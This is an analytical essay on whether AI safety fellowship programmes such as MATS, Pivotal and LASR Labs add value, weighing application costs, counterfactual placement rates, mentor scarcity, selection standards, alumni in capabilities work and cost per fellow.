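The calculator works out what one person gains but doesn't add up the time that all the applicants spend. Pivotal does note that each application slightly lowers everyone else's chances. At an acceptance rate of 3.5%, there are about 29 applicants for each place. If each spends two to four hours on the form, that is roughly 57 to 114 hours per place, or about a sixth to a third of the 360 hours in a nine-week fellowship at 40 hours a week. This leaves out the work tasks, the interviews, and the time staff and mentors spend reading.

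Pivotal shortened its application form for the summer 2026 cohort because the calculator had shown that applying took a meaningful amount of time. If the main form takes up to an hour, applying to a single mentor takes another 15 to 30 minutes, and 3% of applicants are accepted, the total time applicants spend per place falls to at most 42 to 50 hours. Some of the saving will disappear if the shorter form attracts more applicants or encourages people to apply to more mentors.

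Whether this time is well spent depends on how much applicants differ. If the best few are far better researchers than the rest, finding one of them is well worth even 100 hours. If the last person admitted and the first person rejected would do about equally good work, attracting more applicants mostly adds rejections. An applicant who counts "moral pounds" should likewise enter in the calculator only the difference between the good they would do and the good someone else would probably have done in their place.

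## Does each additional programme add value?

A fellowship adds value when its fellows do useful things they wouldn't have done without it. Some people may enter AI safety only because a programme took them. Others would have entered anyway, but start sooner or do better work. As programmes multiply, a fellow's alternative is more often another fellowship. A new programme could have excellent alumni and still add little if an older one would have taken the same people.

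MATS mainly aims to speed people up. Kidd has explained that it emphasises "acceleration over conversion" because producing a researcher takes a long time, many people drop out, and mentors are scarce. Julian Hazell, who made AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, describes this kind of acceleration in Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). He credits the GovAI fellowship and a career grant with making him useful much faster, but thinks he would probably have reached the field regardless. A placement rate doesn't distinguish between him and someone who would otherwise have stayed in another career.

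### Where alumni end up

LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, at organisations including the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and OpenAI. It doesn't say how many alumni it counted, when, or what it accepted as safety work. "Gone on to work" might include someone who held a six-month contract and then left. LASR Labs also looks for people who already want such jobs, so some of them would presumably have found one without the programme.

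MATS has published more detail, from a 2024 survey of alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 people who replied, 78% were working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. This included 49% who had a job or internship in alignment and 29% who were doing independent research. But only 46% of eligible alumni replied. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the roughly 85 others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

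MATS has since reported that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, according to Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring. Because MATS is prestigious, Zurek suspects the rate is lower elsewhere, particularly at short or remote programmes. She also points out that programmes that admit less committed people may lose more of them afterwards, but have more scope to change what they do.

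Neither LASR Labs nor MATS compares its alumni with similar people who didn't attend, so a high placement rate can overstate how many people a programme adds to the field. Suppose one programme places 90 of every 100 fellows, 85 of whom would have entered the field anyway, and another places 60, of whom 30 would have. The first adds 5 people per 100 fellows, while the second adds 30 despite its lower placement rate.

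In its 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni what difference the programme had made. 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without it, but this figure doesn't separate the less confident answers from the more confident ones. About 24% said that MATS had brought publication forward by at least a month. One respondent thought they wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure whether that was a good thing. All these answers are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and respondents may have been inclined to credit a programme that had helped them.

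Pivotal and ERA name some of their alumni's employers but give no overall placement rate. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 of its more than 200 fellows. Pivotal reports that fellows rate the programme's quality 8.8 out of 10, but warns that satisfaction is easy to game and isn't the same as research impact.

Adding these records together would count some successes twice. Pivotal lists PRISM Evals among the organisations its alumni founded, and a respondent to the MATS survey credited MATS with helping to found PRISM Eval, apparently the same organisation. ERA lists Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving among its alumni, but Brewer told Bergal that the later GovAI fellowship was even more helpful.

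Broader evidence comes from a 2023 survey by Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS and LISA. The team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Without prompting, 60% named something the team funded among the four main influences on their careers. This is fairly good evidence that such programmes can change careers. But the team surveyed people who had stayed in the field or seemed promising, and the most common answer was university groups, at 25%, so the survey is weak evidence on whether another London fellowship would add value.

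### Is there a tier below MATS?

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the best data on movement between programmes. Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes that could lead directly to a job. Of these fellows, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. The nine programmes include Pivotal, ERA, GovAI and MATS, but not LASR Labs.

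| | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pivotal** | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| **ERA** | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| **GovAI** | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| **MATS** | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| **All nine** | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

Fellows who did MATS and another programme usually did the other one first, as we would expect if they saw MATS as the programme to work up to. If the order were random, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a hundred. People more often did ERA before other programmes than after them, but only 25 people are involved, and chance alone would produce a split like that about one time in nine. Pivotal's two figures differ by only two people, which is not evidence of a typical order.

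The "after" column is also too low for every programme, because current fellows haven't had time to do another. The MATS figure is probably affected most, since MATS has grown quickly and most of its fellows stay on for extensions. Clay suspects that the other column misses some earlier fellowships, because people leave less prestigious ones off their profiles.

Direct moves between programmes are a better test of whether Pivotal feeds MATS. Clay found six links between MATS and ERA, and 13 between GovAI and ERA. MATS and Pivotal aren't among the ten most common pairings, the last of which has four links, so Clay can't have found more than four between them. On this evidence, MATS comes late in the sequence and ERA may come early, but Pivotal has no clear place.

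Clay thought it inefficient that more than 10% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards, because none of the nine programmes is meant to be much more senior than the others. A reader replied that a fellowship is funding and mentorship for a career change, which might take one person three months and another six. This is convincing for the individual fellow. Someone who moves from Pivotal to ERA for ten weeks counts as a repeat, but someone who spends six months on a Pivotal extension doesn't, despite having had more support. But a second fellowship also takes a place that a newcomer could have had, so how much is lost depends on who that newcomer would have been.

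Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. When readers were surprised that it was so high, Clay explained that he had used no formal definition and had reached the figure by "eyeballing it a bit". Clay noted that MATS had found something similar, but a third of the profiles came from MATS, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

### Mentors and jobs

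A new programme depends on senior researchers to mentor its fellows and to supervise them in jobs afterwards. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that organisations had too few people who could supervise juniors, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. When judging candidates, they most trusted their own experience of working with them or a reference from a colleague they knew.

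Fellowships are good at producing such references. But interviewees complained that three-month projects were often too short to show whether a researcher could work independently or only did well under close supervision. This is a reason to favour extensions, and Pivotal's move to more than 15 weeks, over another nine-week programme.

If supervision limits hiring, a new programme may mostly change who gets the existing jobs. An employer with one vacancy and 20 good candidates might make a slightly better hire if five more apply, but it would still hire only one person. The exception is a fellow who founds an organisation. A respondent to the MATS survey wrote that Apollo Research wouldn't exist without MATS. One such case could outweigh dozens of ordinary placements, so the average placement rate is a poor guide to a programme's value.

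Willing mentors may not be scarce. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. A new programme could use the mentors MATS turned down, but whether it should depends on why they were rejected. Some may have worked on subjects that MATS already covered, and others may have been worse mentors.

### Has expansion lowered standards?

In its reply to the reluctant applicant who questioned its calculator, Pivotal guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes had stayed roughly constant for two years because places, including its own, had grown along with interest. It thought the best fellows had probably become more exceptional and the last person admitted was about as good as before. This impression is worth something because it comes from people who read the applications, but a steady acceptance rate implies a steady standard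 only if the applicants haven't changed.

The argument over MATS has been sharper. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd argued that selective programmes such as MATS can keep standards high even if wider recruitment brings in weaker people, and that growth would probably do more good even if the average researcher got worse. One critic replied that the median MATS participant had clearly got worse, and that half of participants couldn't explain by the end of the programme why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disagreed, citing falling acceptance rates for fellows and mentors and rising mentor ratings and coding scores, but did not publish the data.

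Kidd and the critic were partly measuring different things. Kidd accepted that more mentors now want people who can run experiments quickly and care less about applicants' views on AI strategy. The critic saw taking skilled engineers with no particular concern about the risk as a decline. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth MATS programmes described a much milder decline than the critic did. They thought quality had slipped slightly, but remembered more very weak people in the fourth programme and found most fellows in the eighth very concerned about extinction.

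Prestige makes the problem harder, the critic argued, because a programme that can launch a career attracts people who optimise for getting in. The acceptance rate would be expected to fall if applicants were gaming selection, so a falling rate can't show that selection is working. Kidd replied that rejected applicants hadn't put much pressure on MATS to lower its standards, but applicants who fake commitment can get in without lower standards. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have attended MATS without a stipend, which could reflect dedication or the value of the credential.

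A smaller programme with less prestige might suffer less from this, though it would also be less useful to its honest fellows when they look for work. More programmes at least give good applicants another chance. Zurek notes that even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, and that reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each. But she also found that many fellowships don't fill all their places. If that is because they can't find enough suitable people, another programme adds value only if it finds people they miss.

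### Does the field need more researchers?

In August 2025, a few months after starting to look into the subject, Clay argued that the field was training too many researchers relative to people in other roles. Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for non-researchers, and cited a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism who most wanted people with leadership, policy and media skills. Clay also thought the imbalance reinforced itself, because newcomers see research as the only way in and employers then treat a research fellowship as proof of commitment, even when they are hiring a manager.

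An experienced hiring manager disagreed with the last part. They said they could teach a technical person to manage adequately, but couldn't teach someone with a business degree enough of the technical material to set priorities. On this view, research fellowships also train some of the field's future managers.

By spring 2026 estimates were higher. The organisers of a new residency for generalists (people who run programmes, hire staff and manage projects) estimated that about 20 research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year, compared with about 300 from seven non-research programmes. Zurek also gives a range of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows. The organisers reported that non-research vacancies often drew hundreds of applications but no more than five from people who met the core requirements.

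Neither set out the calculation behind the range. To reach it, twenty programmes would need to average 100 to 125 fellows a year. Pivotal had 38 in 2025, and a LASR cohort is around 20. MATS takes more than 100 at a time, and SPAR has accepted about 300 in a single round. The total is plausible if it includes part-time programmes like SPAR, but then many of the fellows worked only a few hours a week from home. It may also count people twice if they did two programmes in the year.

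Even half that number would be large for a field with perhaps 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. The field can't employ them all unless it grows extraordinarily fast, which strengthens the case for training people to run new organisations. Zurek still thinks more research programmes would be worthwhile if they recruit senior people or train for jobs that employers can't fill, such as research management and AI security. A general programme for junior researchers does neither. GovAI's applied track and Pivotal's governance places are closer to what she has in mind, though most participants do research.

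### Do alumni end up making AI more powerful?

AI companies hire from the same pool of engineers, and some former fellows work on capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. In the 2024 MATS survey, one respondent (1.4%) had such a job, and two more alumni who did replied too late to be counted. MATS's later career data shows about eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities. If 80% work on safety, roughly 10% work on capabilities, far more than in the survey. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of fellows from all nine programmes work at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

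One defence is that there are so few safety researchers that a programme can help even if it sends as many people into capabilities work as into safety. A commenter on Bergal's article imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS added 500 people to each group, the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. But this assumes that the ratio is what matters. Five hundred more capabilities researchers could also bring dangerous systems sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

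Critics also dispute which jobs count as safety work. One alumnus in the MATS survey described their capabilities job as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", which combines safety and capabilities work. Some critics think that safety work inside AI companies mainly helps those companies sell better products, which would make the ratio of eight to one far too favourable. Others go further and count the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as a result of earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk. A fair reply is that anyone who blames those efforts for the companies should also credit them with the movement of people who worry about what the companies are doing.

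At MATS's rate, a new British fellowship with a cohort of 25 would produce two or three capabilities researchers, some of whom would have taken such jobs anyway. That is a real harm, but it would outweigh the work of about 20 safety researchers only if that work were worth very little.

### What automated research changes

AI agents can now do some of the work that fellowships have given to newcomers. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

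Clear questions with measurable answers also suit a team with 12 weeks to write a paper. Such papers will probably be worth less in themselves and tell employers less about who wrote them, though this is an inference from the result. The people Teichman interviewed for MATS expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and demand for research taste and judgment to rise. If they are right, LASR's week of comparing projects may become more valuable than some of the 12 weeks that follow.

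A commenter on Bergal's article went further and guessed that about half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Others replied that most of the good these people do won't come from research, and that newcomers often become useful in under a year. The objection is weaker for policy fellowships, whose fellows also need to persuade people and understand how governments work.

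### What does a fellow cost?

Published grants allow only rough estimates of spending per participant. The £37,359 grant for AI Safety Hub's unpaid programme in 2023 comes to about £1,700 for each of its 22 participants. Pivotal's grant of 354,860 Swiss francs for 15 fellows in 2024 comes to about 23,700 francs each, or around £21,000. If LASR's £230,010 grant paid for one cohort of five teams, it comes to between £11,500 and £15,300 per person. Other donors may also have funded any of these programmes, and a grant can cover staff between cohorts.

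Costs have since risen. LASR Labs now pays each participant £15,000, on top of the cost of food, flights, desks and staff. MATS pays a stipend of nearly $18,000 for 12 weeks, and a technical fellow who used the full computing allowance would cost more than $60,000, excluding housing and staff. None of these figures includes mentors' time, which may be a programme's scarcest resource.

The cost per result depends much more on a programme's added value than on its budget. At £21,000 per fellow, if half the fellows enter the field only because of the programme, each additional person costs £42,000. If only one in ten does, each costs £210,000. If all of them would have entered anyway but start six months sooner, the funder pays £21,000 per fellow for six months of extra work, on top of whatever the fellow's employer pays them.
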